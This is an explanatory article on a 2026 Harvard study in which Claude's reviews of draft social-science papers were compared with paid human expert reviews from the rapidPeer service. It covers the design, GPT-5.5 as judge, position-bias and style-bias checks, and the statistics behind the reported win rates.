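# The Harvard rapidPeer study comparing AI and human peer reviews (2026)

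## Peer review, rapidPeer and the study's claim

The Harvard rapidPeer study, *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (Gary King and Steven Worthington, 2026), compares AI and human reviews of draft research papers. Harvard's rapidPeer service gives social scientists criticism of a draft before they send it to a journal. King and Worthington collected reviews that well-paid experts had written for the service, had an AI model review the same drafts, and concluded that the AI reviews were better. Both authors work at the institute that runs rapidPeer.

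### The two jobs of peer review

In peer review, researchers check one another's work before publication. An author sends a manuscript to a journal, and the journal's editor asks a few researchers in the same field to read it and write reports. The editor then accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for changes. The reports help the editor decide whether to publish and help the author improve the paper. IASSIST Quarterly's *Guidance for Reviewers* puts the editor's decision first and mentions better manuscripts second, as something that "may" follow. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, a report on the Harvard study for the news site PsyPost, put the help to authors first.

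One report can serve both the editor and the author, but the two purposes require different kinds of reading. A reviewer who finds a fatal error early has told the editor most of what the editor needs and might reasonably stop there, but the author would still like comments on the rest of the paper. In *Streamlining the Publication Process with the Magaro Peer Pre-Review Program*, Stephen Chaudoin of Harvard's Department of Government told Gottesman and Bernhardt that journal reviewers concentrate on whatever stands in the way of immediate publication because they know a decision depends on what they write. He said the reviewers who read his drafts through Harvard's service wrote more about what they liked, and he suspected that the same person would have written a different review for a top journal.

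Pre-submission review is advice meant to help authors improve a draft, with no decision attached, while journal review also helps an editor decide. All the human reviews in the Harvard study are pre-submission reviews, which limits what anyone can conclude from it about journals. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, one of the earliest responses, made the same distinction, arguing that the result bears on improving papers but that an accountable person still has to judge what a field should read. The newsletter Scalene (2025) had already summarised a *Nature* article by Giorgio Gilestro that also relied on peer review's two purposes.

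People look for alternatives to journal review partly because it is slow. Worthington, who was recommending a faster service, told Gottesman and Bernhardt that a first set of reviews takes two months to a year, and the whole process six months to three years. Cases within that range are easy to find. Turner complained in October 2026 that a paper he had co-written on using AI to relieve overburdened peer review had been in review for more than six months, although he and his co-authors had completed a revision in under a week.

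Journal reviewers are also nearly always unpaid, as Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, and much of the work falls to graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before. It tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people, but that is still only roughly one member per paper, and each paper needs several readers.

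Editors now send an average of 4.5 invitations to secure one review, up from 2.3 in 2018, according to eight years of data from the ScholarOne submission system (Silverchair, 2026). The pool of reviewers grew by 54% between 2018 and 2025, so editors have plenty of people to ask, but a larger share of those they ask now decline.

Luck also plays a part in peer review. *A Political Science Peer Review and Publication Consortium*, a proposal for reforming review in that field, describes reviews and their outcomes as "highly stochastic", meaning that a paper's fate depends a good deal on who happens to read it. King and Worthington list low agreement between reviewers among the known faults of the system. They give no figure for it, and the studies they cite date from 2010 and 2012, so the evidence on this point is older than the evidence on recruitment.

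### How rapidPeer works

Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science (IQSS), founded in 2005, is the university's largest social science research centre. In early 2019 it launched what it then called the Peer Pre-Review Program, which aimed to separate the helpful feedback in peer review from the publication decision and offer it early enough for an author to act on it. Senior academics already get similar feedback by sending drafts to friends, but Worthington argued to Gottesman and Bernhardt that people early in their careers often lack such friends. Social Science One, a research programme based at IQSS, planned to offer the same kind of review to its grantees and expected it to help most at smaller institutions with few strong scholars in a given field.

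The member universities, however, all had plenty of strong scholars. Washington University in St. Louis became the first outside partner in April 2023, through its Weidenbaum Center. Notre Dame joined later through its Rooney Center, which announced that the university was one of only three members. Salazar (2023), in *IQSS Welcomes WashU into Magaro Peer Pre-Review Consortium*, says a gift from Alexander and Diviya Magaro made the programme possible, and it carried their name. The name rapidPeer was in use by the end of July 2024, the date on a planning chart in IQSS's *Roadmap*.

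According to rapidPeer's *Submissions*, the service is open to senior and junior faculty at the three universities and to postdoctoral researchers. Graduate students may use it for a job market paper, which doctoral students submit when applying for academic posts. Recent graduates may use it for two years, for papers that come out of their dissertations. "Social science" here includes public health, law, history and business, but the research must concern human beings "as whole organisms", which excludes work on a particular anatomical or metabolic system. The service has either applied that rule loosely or started applying it late, since the past papers shown in IQSS's *rapidPeer* include one on how the brain's visual cortex represents nearby scenes.

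Researchers can submit a finished paper, a rough draft, a single section, a grant proposal, a book proposal or a pre-registration plan, which sets out their hypotheses and methods before they collect data. Taylor Carlson, a political scientist at Washington University, submitted the plan for a complex and expensive study. The reviewer noticed things that she and her collaborator had overlooked, and they changed the design before going into the field. Journal reviewers normally see a study only after the data are in, when it is too late to make such changes. WashU picked this example for its own announcement of the partnership, but it shows how the service is meant to work.

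An author requests an account through a form, and an administrator sets it up by hand, according to rapidPeer's *Help* page. The author then uploads a PDF without names on it and separately enters every author's name and institution. The author can also list people who should not review the work, say what type of journal the paper is for, and point to sections that need particular attention. rapidPeer aims to deliver the reviews within 30 days, and WashU's reported average of just under four weeks in 2023 suggests that this is realistic. In *About the Journal*, rapidPeer also asks authors to acknowledge the service in the paper, as a signal that independent experts have already read it.

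It is less clear who picks the reviewers. King and Worthington write that experts in the field choose them carefully, from institutions other than their own. But the checklist in rapidPeer's *Submissions* requires every author to name eight to ten potential reviewers from outside the authors' institutions. In 2023 WashU described this as optional, saying authors could suggest eight to ten people or leave the choice to the programme's associate editors. These accounts are consistent if authors nominate reviewers and an editor then chooses, from the list or from outside it. It is not known how often the reviewer came from the author's list.

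That gap matters a little for the study, because an author who can choose reviewers freely will name people who understand the work, and perhaps people who are likely to approve of it. Reviewers who understand the work would write reviews that are harder for an AI model to match, while those inclined to approve of it would be gentler and possibly less thorough.

The reviews are double-blind, meaning that neither the authors nor the reviewer is told who the other is. Blinding is meant to let reviewers be frank with eminent authors and to keep an author's reputation from influencing the review. Kosuke Imai, a Harvard professor of government and statistics who had used the service five or six times, told Gottesman and Bernhardt that mutual anonymity made reviewers comfortable about criticising the work. However, according to *A Political Science Peer Review and Publication Consortium*, reviewers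 often know whose manuscript they are reading even when the process is blind. At rapidPeer, authors might also be able to guess the reviewer from the ten names they supplied.

The main difference between rapidPeer and a journal is that rapidPeer pays its reviewers. Salazar calls the payment a stipend, and King and Worthington say that reviewers are paid well. In 2023, WashU quoted its faculty a price of typically $500 per submission "at cost", which gives a rough idea of the payment but may not equal the reviewer's fee. IQSS now describes the service as free to authors. Reviewers are also told that good work will probably bring them another paid review or the chance to submit a paper of their own, incentives that journal referees seldom have.

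### The authors and their claim

King holds a University Professorship at Harvard and directs IQSS, where Worthington is director of data science. Neither had an obvious motive to embarrass human reviewers. Worthington had told Gottesman and Bernhardt that journal reviews could come to look more like the institute's own, which he called the ideal model from a researcher's point of view. According to Jones (2026), in *AI Article Review “Better Than Humans at Their Best”*, King set out to prove the value of human reviews. In the paper, however, King and Worthington write that research on earlier models had led them to expect AI to win in some areas, some of the time.

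The study claims that AI reviews of draft papers are now better than reviews by well-paid human experts, "by every measure we could construct". The AI reviewer was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three former journal editors, judging separately, preferred Claude's reviews by wide margins. Claude's reviews also contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

The word "dominate" in the title fits what the authors mean, though Turner disliked it. In decision theory, one option dominates another when it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. That is a stronger claim than a higher average, because a single area in which people did better would refute it. The claim covers only what the study measured. Pre-submission review is meant to improve papers, but King and Worthington measured the quality of the advice, not how much the papers improved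 after revision.

The phrase "at their best" refers to experts who are paid well and told to be constructive. Paul Bloom, who edits *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, had suggested comparing AI with the reviewer an editor can actually get, who is tired, overburdened and unpaid. Turner presents the Harvard study as the experiment Bloom asked for, but King and Worthington compared AI with stronger reviewers. If an AI model can beat these experts, it presumably beats ordinary referees too. That inference is reasonable for advice to authors but not for the editor's decision, because rapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal or meets a particular standard. The reviews therefore don't show how well the human experts would have judged those things.

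*Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the authors disclosed a conflict of interest because they helped create and run rapidPeer, and that they said the findings did not favour the service. That is a fair account of the verdict, but their interest lies more in describing the human reviews as the best available, which makes both rapidPeer and the AI's win look more impressive.

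The paper exists in two versions, and the commentary is not all about the same one. King and Worthington dated the first version 22 October 2026 and put the abstract online that day. The revision, dated 28 October, keeps the same abstract but gives the robustness checks their own section and moves the authors' ratings of the human reviews from the appendix into the main text. Turner wrote on 24 October, when only the first version was available. EconoTimes covered the revision on 29 October, and the reports by Jones and Dolan followed on 5 and 12 November.

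The study remains a working paper, which researchers circulate before a journal has accepted it. Dolan noted that it had not yet gone through peer review, but AI models have reviewed it. The authors thank "various AI models" for helpful comments, and within two days of the first version Turner had asked Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model from the same company as the study's AI reviewer, to referee the paper as if for the journal *PNAS*.

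## The human and AI reviews that were compared

King and Worthington used 134 human reviews of 124 papers, which researchers had sent to rapidPeer between 2019 and 2026. Ten of the papers had two reviews each. Claude wrote one review of each paper in each of its two set-ups, so for those ten papers the same Claude review was compared with both human reviews. The study's 134 pairs therefore contain 124 different AI reviews.

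### The papers

The study included every eligible paper submitted. This removes the easiest way to bias such a comparison, which is to leave out the papers on which the human reviewers did well. IQSS also offers reviews of grant proposals and pre-registration plans, but the study covers only papers.

The set of papers is small, at fewer than twenty a year, and rather select. The drafts come from the service's three member universities and probably contain fewer gross errors than the average journal submission, so the study provides little evidence about how people and AI models compare on weak papers. King and Worthington acknowledge some of these limits. According to EconoTimes, they wrote that more evidence was needed to know whether the result holds beyond rapidPeer and the social sciences.

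King and Worthington say the set covers "a wide range of research", including statistical analyses, formal mathematical models and purely qualitative studies, which rest on material such as interviews or archives. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, objected that the papers were almost exclusively quantitative or empirical, with little qualitative work. Erz took this from a Bluesky post whose author had gone through the study's online appendix.

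King and Worthington's description and Erz's could both be true. King and Worthington name the kinds of research in the set but don't say how much there is of each, so a set with, for example, 120 statistical papers and four interview studies would fit both descriptions. Some tilt toward quantitative research is also to be expected, since rapidPeer belongs to an institute for quantitative social science, although it accepts qualitative work too.

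The mix of methods matters because reviewing an interview study differs from reviewing a regression. In a statistical paper, much of what a reviewer has to check is in the manuscript, such as whether the statistical model suits the design or whether the text agrees with the tables. A reviewer of an archival history relies more on knowing the period and the archive, and the manuscript includes only excerpts from that archive. An AI model might review statistical papers well and archival histories poorly.

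Erz's objection is limited by the fact that GPT-5.5, the AI judge, never preferred a human review in both orders of presentation, including for the qualitative papers. The only remaining problem is that a handful of such papers is too few to support a general conclusion about qualitative research. Applying the result to history or anthropology would require a larger sample.

### The human reviews

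rapidPeer asks its reviewers to read the entire paper, make constructive suggestions throughout and write at least 1.5 to 2 pages. King and Worthington contrast this with two habits they have seen in journal reviewers: looking for a fatal flaw on page 3 so as to be able to stop reading, and making the review more about the reviewer's own work than it should be. The guidelines have 13 items, according to 新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's report on the study, and they suggest many ways of being useful to the author.

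The minimum length, a page and a half of single-spaced text, is around 750 words. King and Worthington later compared the reviews in up to seven areas, such as methods, framing, and figures and tables, so a review could meet the service's requirements with only about a hundred words on each.

King and Worthington say that these reviews are "of exceptionally high quality" in their own judgment and in that of rapidPeer's PhD-holding staff and the authors who received them. King, Worthington and the staff work for the institute that runs the service, so the authors' opinion counts for more. rapidPeer surveyed the authors a week after delivery, and 65 of the 74 who answered (88%) rated their review as high or very high in quality. The median score for willingness to recommend the service to other faculty was 10 out of 10.

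These are good ratings, but a fair number of authors probably didn't give one. If rapidPeer sent one questionnaire for each of the 124 papers, 50 of them (40%) went unanswered. People who liked the free service may well have been more likely to respond than people who didn't. If everyone who didn't respond was disappointed, the share of satisfied authors would fall from 88% to 52%. That is implausible, because busy professors ignore surveys for many reasons, but the true figure could still be well below 88% even if nobody misreported anything.

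The survey came after a week, when most authors will have read the review but not yet revised the paper or heard from a journal, so the ratings reflect first impressions. No author had an AI review of the same draft for comparison, so a high rating does not show that the author would have preferred the human review to an AI one.

In one of the testimonials that Harvard IQSS prints, Yuhua Wang of Harvard calls the reviews "helpful, detailed" and says that without them a journal would have rejected the paper out of hand. This is stronger praise than a survey score because it concerns what happened to the paper, but the service chose which testimonials to print.

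The praise from editors has less evidence behind it. King and Worthington write that they "informally consulted" former editors of major journals, and that all of them called the reviews among the best they had seen. They don't say how many editors they asked, and the editors presumably knew whose reviews they were judging, which may have made them polite. The abstract omits the word "informally" and says the reviews were "judged to be of unusually high quality by journal editors and authors".

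The human reviews were probably no worse than those unpaid referees send to journals, given how rapidPeer picks and rewards its reviewers. King and Worthington say they know of no human reviews written under better conditions. Those conditions are well documented. It is plausible that the reviews themselves were exceptional, but the evidence for this comes from satisfied customers and an informal consultation.

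King and Worthington write that, "near as we can tell", people rather than AI wrote the human reviews. They give three reasons. Many of the reviews predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The quality and style of the reviews did not change over time. The reviewers were also paid and were responsible for their work.

The first ground is decisive for the early reviews but doesn't apply to the later ones, and AI use among reviewers has become common elsewhere. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) cites results from an AI detector that classified about 21% of reviews at ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference, as fully AI-generated and found some sign of AI use in more than half. Machine learning researchers may be unusually quick to use such tools, but Scalene reported that nearly 40% of reviews at *Organization Science*, a journal much closer to rapidPeer's fields, now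 contain some AI-generated text. At ICML 2026, another machine learning conference, the organisers randomly assigned reviewers to different AI policies, and 22.5% of the surveyed reviewers in the group barred from using AI admitted using it anyway, according to 新智元.

A fee may make reviewers more conscientious, but it also gives them a reason to finish quickly. The best evidence that people wrote the reviews from 2023 onwards is therefore that the style stayed steady. If a third of the recent reviewers had pasted in chatbot text, the style would probably have shifted. But it could easily have stayed the same if reviewers had only asked a model for missing references or a list of weaknesses and then written the reviews themselves.

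Such help from AI would blur the comparison, but it is unlikely to explain the result. A reviewer who took good ideas from an AI model would have strengthened the human reviews and reduced Claude's lead. Only careless copying from a weak model would have increased that lead, and such copying is the kind of AI use most likely to be noticeable in a review's style.

### How Claude wrote its reviews

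For each paper, King and Worthington gave Claude Opus 4.8 the manuscript, including figures and tables but without the authors' names, and one of two sets of instructions. They ran the model at its maximum reasoning setting, which lets it reason at the greatest length before answering. Each review came from a separate call that carried over nothing from any other paper. They then repeated the procedure with the other set of instructions, for a total of 248 AI reviews, 124 in each condition.

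The researchers kept one review per paper and condition, so they could not generate five and enter the best. The study therefore doesn't measure how much Claude's reviews of the same paper vary between attempts. This hardly matters for an average over 124 papers, but it might matter more to an author who runs the model once on one draft.

Researchers had submitted their unpublished drafts for a human expert to read, so sending them to a commercial AI model raised a question of confidentiality. Erz, who criticizes other aspects of the study, credits the study's authors with handling this properly. They went to Harvard's institutional review board, the committee that vets research involving people, and took steps to keep the papers out of Anthropic's and OpenAI's training data. Turner notes that they disclosed using an enterprise account.

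In the matched condition, Claude received rapidPeer's reviewer guidelines word for word and had no tools. In the tuned condition, it received a prompt written for Claude and could search the web.

| | Human reviewer | Claude, matched | Claude, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manuscript | Without authors' names | The same | The same |
| Instructions | rapidPeer's guidelines | The same guidelines | A prompt written for Claude |
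| Supplementary files | Yes | No | No |
| Web | Presumably | No | Yes, 12.4 searches per review on average |
| Work published after the submission | No | Possibly, through training data | Possibly, through training data and the web |
| Number of reviews | 134 | 124 | 124 |

The first set-up, called "matched", did not quite match the human reviewers' situation. King and Worthington mention two differences. The human reviewers could open the supplementary files, where social scientists often put proofs, survey questions and extra statistical checks, and Claude could not. Claude, however, had a possible advantage because its training data might include work that appeared after the submission. The human reviewers presumably had another advantage, since they could look up a half-remembered article, while Claude in the matched condition had to rely on memory.

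The tuned prompt is more demanding than the guidelines. 新智元 compares it to a strict supervisor's instructions. Claude had to read the text and figures closely and search for earlier research that the authors had missed. It could cite only works it had found in a search, and had to include a link. It also had to identify the problems the whole paper depended on, put the two or three most important first, and leave out courtesies and padding.

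King and Worthington say that they wrote the prompt before any judging took place, never adjusted it in response to the scores, and left the judging criteria out of it. If they had kept rewording it until GPT-5.5 gave higher scores, the study would have measured how well they could tailor the prompt to GPT-5.5's scoring. The prompt still overlaps somewhat with the criteria, because it stresses figures and missing literature, and "figures and tables" and "sources" are two of the seven review areas. But it would be hard to write sensible instructions for a reviewer without mentioning figures or literature, and rapidPeer could have given its human reviewers the same advice.

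The tuned condition both changes the prompt and adds web access, so when tuned reviews do better than matched ones, the comparison alone can't show how much each change contributed.

The matched condition is the better test of whether Claude reviews a paper better than an expert with the same brief. The tuned condition will matter more to an author deciding what to do with a draft, who can leave web search on and doesn't have to use guidelines written for people. The headline figures, including the 132 decided pairs, come from the tuned reviews, while the claim audit used the matched ones. Press accounts don't always distinguish the two conditions. Turner, for example, mentions only the shared instructions before giving the headline result, so a reader could easily conclude that Claude achieved that result using only the human reviewers' guidelines.

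Claude Opus 4.8 was no longer the latest model when King and Worthington published their finding that "the latest AI" won in every area. Opus 5.5, which Turner used to referee the paper, was already out. Such a delay is hard to avoid in a study that has to generate, judge and check reviews, but it means the result probably understates how good a review an author could have got from an AI model that week. A newer model isn't necessarily a better reviewer, but the human reviews in the study are fixed and the models keep improving.

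### Whether Claude benefited from later work

An expert who reviewed a draft in 2019 knew the literature as it stood then. Claude reviewed the same draft years later, and its training data may include newer text, such as the published version of the paper, replies to it and failed attempts to replicate it. Removing the authors' names doesn't help much, because a model could recognise a paper by its title, data or argument.

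A model that had trained on the published article would have a real advantage in reviewing the draft. Suppose a journal's referees required a check for some alternative explanation, and the check appears in the published article. The model might recommend the same check for the draft. The recommendation would look perceptive, but the model would only be repeating what the referees had noticed.

King and Worthington tested whether hindsight helped Claude by comparing its scores across years of submission. Older drafts have had years to be published and discussed, while drafts from 2026 have had almost no time, so if hindsight were helping, Claude should do better on the older ones. 新智元 reports that without web access, Claude's reviews averaged 8.2 on GPT-5.5's scale from 0 to 10 for papers submitted up to 2022, and 8.1 for papers from 2025 and 2026.

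A difference of 0.1 is negligible compared with the gap between Claude and the human reviewers, whose reviews averaged about 6. The test isn't conclusive, because it compares different papers. The recent drafts might have been easier to review well, which would hide some benefit from hindsight on the old ones. But for hindsight to explain Claude's lead, it would have to add about two points on the old papers, and the recent drafts would have to be easier by almost exactly the same amount, which is unlikely. The worry about hindsight therefore looks more or less answered for the matched condition.

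The use of later work is harder to rule out in the tuned condition, because Claude could look it up instead of having to remember it. Claude was prompted to search for research the authors had missed, and unless those searches were limited by date, a search about a 2019 draft could return an article from 2023 or the published version of the draft itself, neither of which a reviewer in 2019 could have recommended. The problem is likely to be worst in the sources area, where the whole task is to find relevant literature. The fairest pairs for judging the tuned reviews are those from 2025 and 2026, when the human reviewer and Claude had nearly the same literature to search.

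## How GPT-5.5 compared the reviews, and what it preferred

King and Worthington left most of the judging to GPT-5.5, which comes from a different company than Claude, so that no model would grade its own work or a closely related model's. According to 新智元, they first removed the formatting and anything that identified a review's origin. GPT-5.5 then had to choose between two plain-text reviews of the same paper.

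### The steps of the judging

GPT-5.5 first decided, from the paper alone, which of the study's seven review areas applied. Dolan lists these areas as theory and idea, methods, weaknesses, framing, communication, figures and tables, and sources. If a paper had no figures, for example, a review couldn't lose credit for not discussing them. King and Worthington then fixed the list of areas for that paper.

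Doing this step first matters. If GPT-5.5 had already read Claude's review, it might have listed the topics Claude happened to cover and then marked the human reviewer down for missing them.

Once the list was fixed, GPT-5.5 ranked the two reviews overall and within each area on the list, and rated each review from 0 to 10.

GPT-5.5 made the overall ranking from the reviews alone, without the manuscript, so it could assess whether a criticism was specific and well argued but not whether it was true. For example, a complaint that the manuscript never tested a rival explanation would look just as convincing if the manuscript did include that test. King and Worthington cite earlier work showing that overall quality scores can be too high for AI reviews that are fluent but have little to do with the manuscript. They later repeated the ranking with the manuscript included and ran a separate claim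 audit.

### Why each pair appeared in both orders

AI judges sometimes favour a text because of its position, for example because they read it first. If Claude's review had always come first, that bias alone could have made it win. GPT-5.5 therefore compared each pair of reviews twice, once in each order, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

Take an invented example. A researcher submits a draft about how village councils settle land disputes, based on interviews, with no figures or tables. GPT-5.5 reads the draft and drops "figures and tables", which leaves six areas. It then compares the human review with Claude's, overall and in each area. Four of the seven comparisons might come out like this:

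| Comparison | Choice with the human review first | Choice with Claude's review first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | Claude | Claude | Claude wins |
| Methods | Claude | Claude | Claude wins |
| Framing | Human | Human | Human wins |
| Communication | Human | Claude | Undecided |

In the last row, GPT-5.5 chose whichever review came first, so neither review wins. If it does the same in the overall ranking, the whole pair counts as undecided.

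Under this rule, a judge that always picked the first review would leave every pair undecided, and one that chose at random would leave about half undecided. In the tuned condition, GPT-5.5 left two of 134 pairs undecided. EconoTimes reports that it changed its choice in those pairs when the order changed. Position therefore had almost no influence on the overall result. GPT-5.5 could still have other biases, such as a preference for AI-written prose, which the rule can't detect because the prose is the same in either order.

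### The results

GPT-5.5 never ranked a human review above Claude's overall. 新智元 reports that Claude's win rate in the tuned condition was 100% for weaknesses, methods and sources, 99% for figures and tables, and 92% each for theory and idea, framing, and communication.

GPT-5.5's own results run from 92% to 100%, although King and Worthington write in their summary of the main chart that the AI review ranked higher in 87 to 100 percent of pairs "overall and in every review area". The 87% figure almost certainly comes from the three former editors, who chose Claude's review 26 times out of 30. None of the seven areas has a win rate that low, and the overall results include the editors' judgments, according to the chart's caption, which Turner reproduces.

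A win rate of 92% in an area leaves 8%, or about 11 pairs if the area applied to all 134. Some of those pairs may be undecided, depending on how the authors calculated the percentage. In the rest, GPT-5.5 consistently preferred the human expert's review in that area, such as framing, though it never preferred the expert's review overall.

The human reviewers did best on sources in the matched condition, where Claude had no web access and won only 62% of the time. An expert who knows a field's literature can apparently compete with a model that has to cite from memory. With web search and the tuned prompt, Claude's win rate on sources rose to 100%. Hindsight could have helped Claude most there, so the 100% is less impressive than the same figure for methods.

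Claude's tuned reviews also received higher ratings, averaging 8.7 out of 10 compared with 6.0 for the human reviews. According to 新智元, the gap was widest for sources, at 9.55 against 4.73, and for figures and tables, at 7.57 against 2.95.

The 2.95 partly reflects how many human reviewers wrote nothing about the figures. Some will have overlooked them, but others may have checked them, found nothing wrong and sensibly used their page and a half for other points. GPT-5.5 had no way to tell these cases apart, and almost any sensible remark about a figure would beat no remark. This doesn't explain the results for methods or weaknesses, because hardly any reviewer leaves those out and Claude won every time there too.

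### How often and by how much

A win rate measures how often GPT-5.5 preferred a review, not by how much. If GPT-5.5 had preferred Claude's review for every paper, Claude's win rate would have been 100% whether the human reviews were slightly worse or worthless.

When a reviewer already wins almost every comparison, its win rate can barely rise even if its reviews improve. 凤凰网's *陶哲轩尴尬了，哈佛研究显示AI审稿比专家强* (2026), an article that a user posted on a Chinese news portal, reports that Claude won all 134 pairs in the matched condition and 132 in the tuned one, which had a better prompt and web access. The ratings suggest that these changes improved Claude's reviews, which averaged 8.7 in the tuned condition and a little over 8 in the matched condition in the years for which 新智元 gives figures.

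Most of Claude's lead in the ratings didn't depend on the tuned condition. With only the human reviewers' guidelines, Claude already scored about two points above the experts, and the new prompt and web search together added roughly half a point.

A two-point difference is hard to interpret because GPT-5.5's scale has no natural unit. Nobody has shown that a review rated 8 leads to a better paper than one rated 6, or that the step from 6 to 7 is as large as the step from 8 to 9. The ratings are most useful for comparing gaps with one another. For instance, Claude's lead was much larger on sources than overall.

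新智元 reports that King and Worthington took the 40% of human reviews with the highest ratings and picked out the 28 pairs in which the human reviewer came closest to Claude. The experts won none of these pairs, and the highest-rated human review was 0.7 points behind.

A win rate near 100% requires only that the typical gap between paired scores be large compared with how much the gap varies from pair to pair. Erz finds such a rate suspicious in itself because social scientists are usually happy with an r² of about 0.3, meaning that their model explains some 30% of the variation in an outcome, but r² and win rate measure different things. If 134 ten-year-olds were paired with 134 professional basketball players, the player would be taller every time. Suppose that Claude's average lead of 2.7 points had a standard deviation of one point (an invented figure) and that the leads followed a bell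 curve. The human review would then score higher in about one pair in 300, so a sample of 134 would probably contain no such pair.

Erz would do better to question what GPT-5.5 was measuring. The result shows that Claude's reviews had much more of some trait that GPT-5.5 prefers. That trait may or may not be quality, and comparing more pairs of reviews wouldn't help to determine which.

### 132 or 134

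Accounts of the study differ on how many times GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review, and EconoTimes traced the discrepancy to the paper itself. The main text and a results table report a preference for the AI review in all 132 decided pairs, while the main chart appears to show 134 out of 134. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

The article on 凤凰网 gives both numbers, but for different conditions. It reports that GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in all 134 pairs for the matched reviews, and in 132 pairs, with two undecided, for the tuned ones. If that is right, both numbers are correct, and Turner's statement that GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review "every time" is true of the matched condition.

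But this doesn't fully account for the chart. According to King and Worthington, the chart shows the AI review ahead in at least 87% of pairs in every area. In the matched condition, the figure for sources was only 62%, so the chart's results by area must come from the tuned reviews. An overall count from the matched reviews wouldn't belong beside them. The authors may have mixed the two conditions, or they may have plotted 100% of the decided pairs and labelled it with the number of pairs compared.

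Dolan gives a third count, reporting that the AI review won "at least 132 of 134 pairs" in the later check, when GPT-5.5 also had the manuscript. This is a different test from the headline one, although 132 appears in both. "At least" suggests that the check had more than one result, with 132 the lowest.

The study's conclusion hardly depends on which count belongs where, because the lowest is 132 out of 134 (98.5%) and none includes a win for a human review.

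### What zero human wins can show

GPT-5.5 preferred the human review in none of the 132 pairs, but the true rate at which it would prefer human reviews of similar papers could still be above zero. If that rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no human wins in 132 independent pairs would be 0.99^132, or about 27%, so a 1% rate is consistent with the result. If the rate were 5%, the chance would be about 0.1%, which makes that rate very hard to believe.

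Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the rate that would produce a count of zero only 5% of the time. The "rule of three" approximates this rate by dividing three by the number of cases, and 3/132 is about 2.3%. The study is therefore compatible with GPT-5.5 preferring the expert's review in up to roughly one pair in 44.

This calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, which isn't quite true. If Claude wrote an especially good review of one of the ten papers with two human reviews, it probably won twice for the same reason. Counting each paper once leaves at least 122 cases and raises the limit only to about 2.5%. Counting the two undecided pairs as human wins would give the experts 1.5% of the pairs, with an upper limit a little below 5%.

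All these limits apply only to GPT-5.5's preferences about drafts like those sent to rapidPeer, not to how often an author or an editor would prefer the human review. They would be just as tight if GPT-5.5 were badly biased. In *Is AI review better than human review?*, Li (2026) repeats the objection that AI models think alike. If that similarity decided these comparisons, all 132 wins share the same flaw.

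### Where the seven areas came from

Erz also objects to the areas of comparison. Relying on a Bluesky post about the study's appendix, he says that King and Worthington used a language model to generate the areas as well as to compare the reviews, and that they never checked the areas against ones devised by people. He wanted a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two judges agree beyond what would be expected by chance.

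Dolan, however, describes the seven as rapidPeer's own evaluation areas, which would mean people at Harvard chose them. The guidelines for human reviewers don't settle the matter, because they have 13 items rather than seven. Both accounts could be true if a model condensed rapidPeer's 13 items into seven headings. Or someone may have misread the step in which King and Worthington say they "had the AI decide which review topics were relevant to each paper", and confused choosing from a list with writing one.

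The list of seven areas is ordinary, whoever drew it up. Most social scientists would name theory, methods, weaknesses and sources if asked what a review should cover. Claude won at least 92% of the time in all seven, so it would be far ahead however the areas were weighted, even if methods counted double or figures were ignored.

The claim that AI wins in every area applies only to the seven areas compared, and adding another, such as restraint, could make a difference. King and Worthington joke, according to 凤凰网, that an AI reviewer can be so pedantic that it accepts 2+2=4 but complains that the author hasn't defined the plus sign. None of the seven areas specifically covers sparing the author such comments, and a reviewer with something to say about every topic tends to do better in a comparison split into topics. An expert who picks the three problems that matter and leaves out the other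 twenty may be helping the author but get little credit for it in the area rankings. That kind of judgment could have counted in the overall ranking, where GPT-5.5 still preferred Claude's reviews.

The study lacks a test of whether people agree with GPT-5.5 in each of the seven areas, which would have been easy to run. A few social scientists could have ranked a sample of the same pairs in each area without seeing GPT-5.5's answers. The three former editors' judgments appear only among the overall results, so they can't show whether a person would agree that Claude was better on theory or on framing. The results by area are therefore less well supported than the overall result.

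## Whether the AI judge favoured AI writing

GPT-5.5 might have favoured Claude's reviews because they were written in the style of an AI model, a possibility that occurred to Turner as soon as he read the result. It might also have favoured longer reviews, or fluent comments that would fit almost any paper. Or it might share Claude's standards for what a reviewer should say, including any that are wrong. 新智元 counts ten kinds of robustness checks in the study, several of which address these possibilities.

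### A taste for AI-written text

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, borrowed a design from research on hiring discrimination, in which employers receive similar applications under different names. They asked language models to choose between consumer products, academic papers and films, each described by either a person or a model. The models tended to choose the items that a model had described. The AI descriptions might have been better, so the researchers also asked people to choose, and people favoured the AI descriptions less than the models did. Some of the models' preference therefore seems to be for AI prose itself, though people's choices are only a rough guide to which description is better.

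King and Worthington cite this work as one of two reasons to distrust an AI judge. They chose a judge from a different company, which guards against a model favouring its own writing, a bias that Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had reported. But that doesn't help if models rate AI-written text higher in general.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) suggests that models favour model-written text whether or not they wrote it themselves. It reanalyses the results from *AI-AI Bias* by which model wrote the descriptions and which model chose between them, and found no detectable extra preference when the same model did both. On that evidence, GPT-5.5 would favour Claude's prose about as much as Claude would, so using another company's model as the judge would give little protection against the bias.

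It is less clear how much this preference matters when the texts are reviews. Both papers rest on the same experiments, which used much older models than GPT-5.5. A short description of a film or a product also contains little besides presentation, so style can easily decide the choice. Two reviews of the same paper may raise different points, which a judge can compare as well as their style.

King and Worthington tested directly whether the judge favoured the AI's writing style. They had Claude rewrite all 134 human reviews in that style while keeping the arguments the same, and GPT-5.5 compared the rewritten reviews with Claude's own. According to 新智元, none of the rewritten reviews won, and the average rating of the human reviews fell from 5.93 to 5.87.

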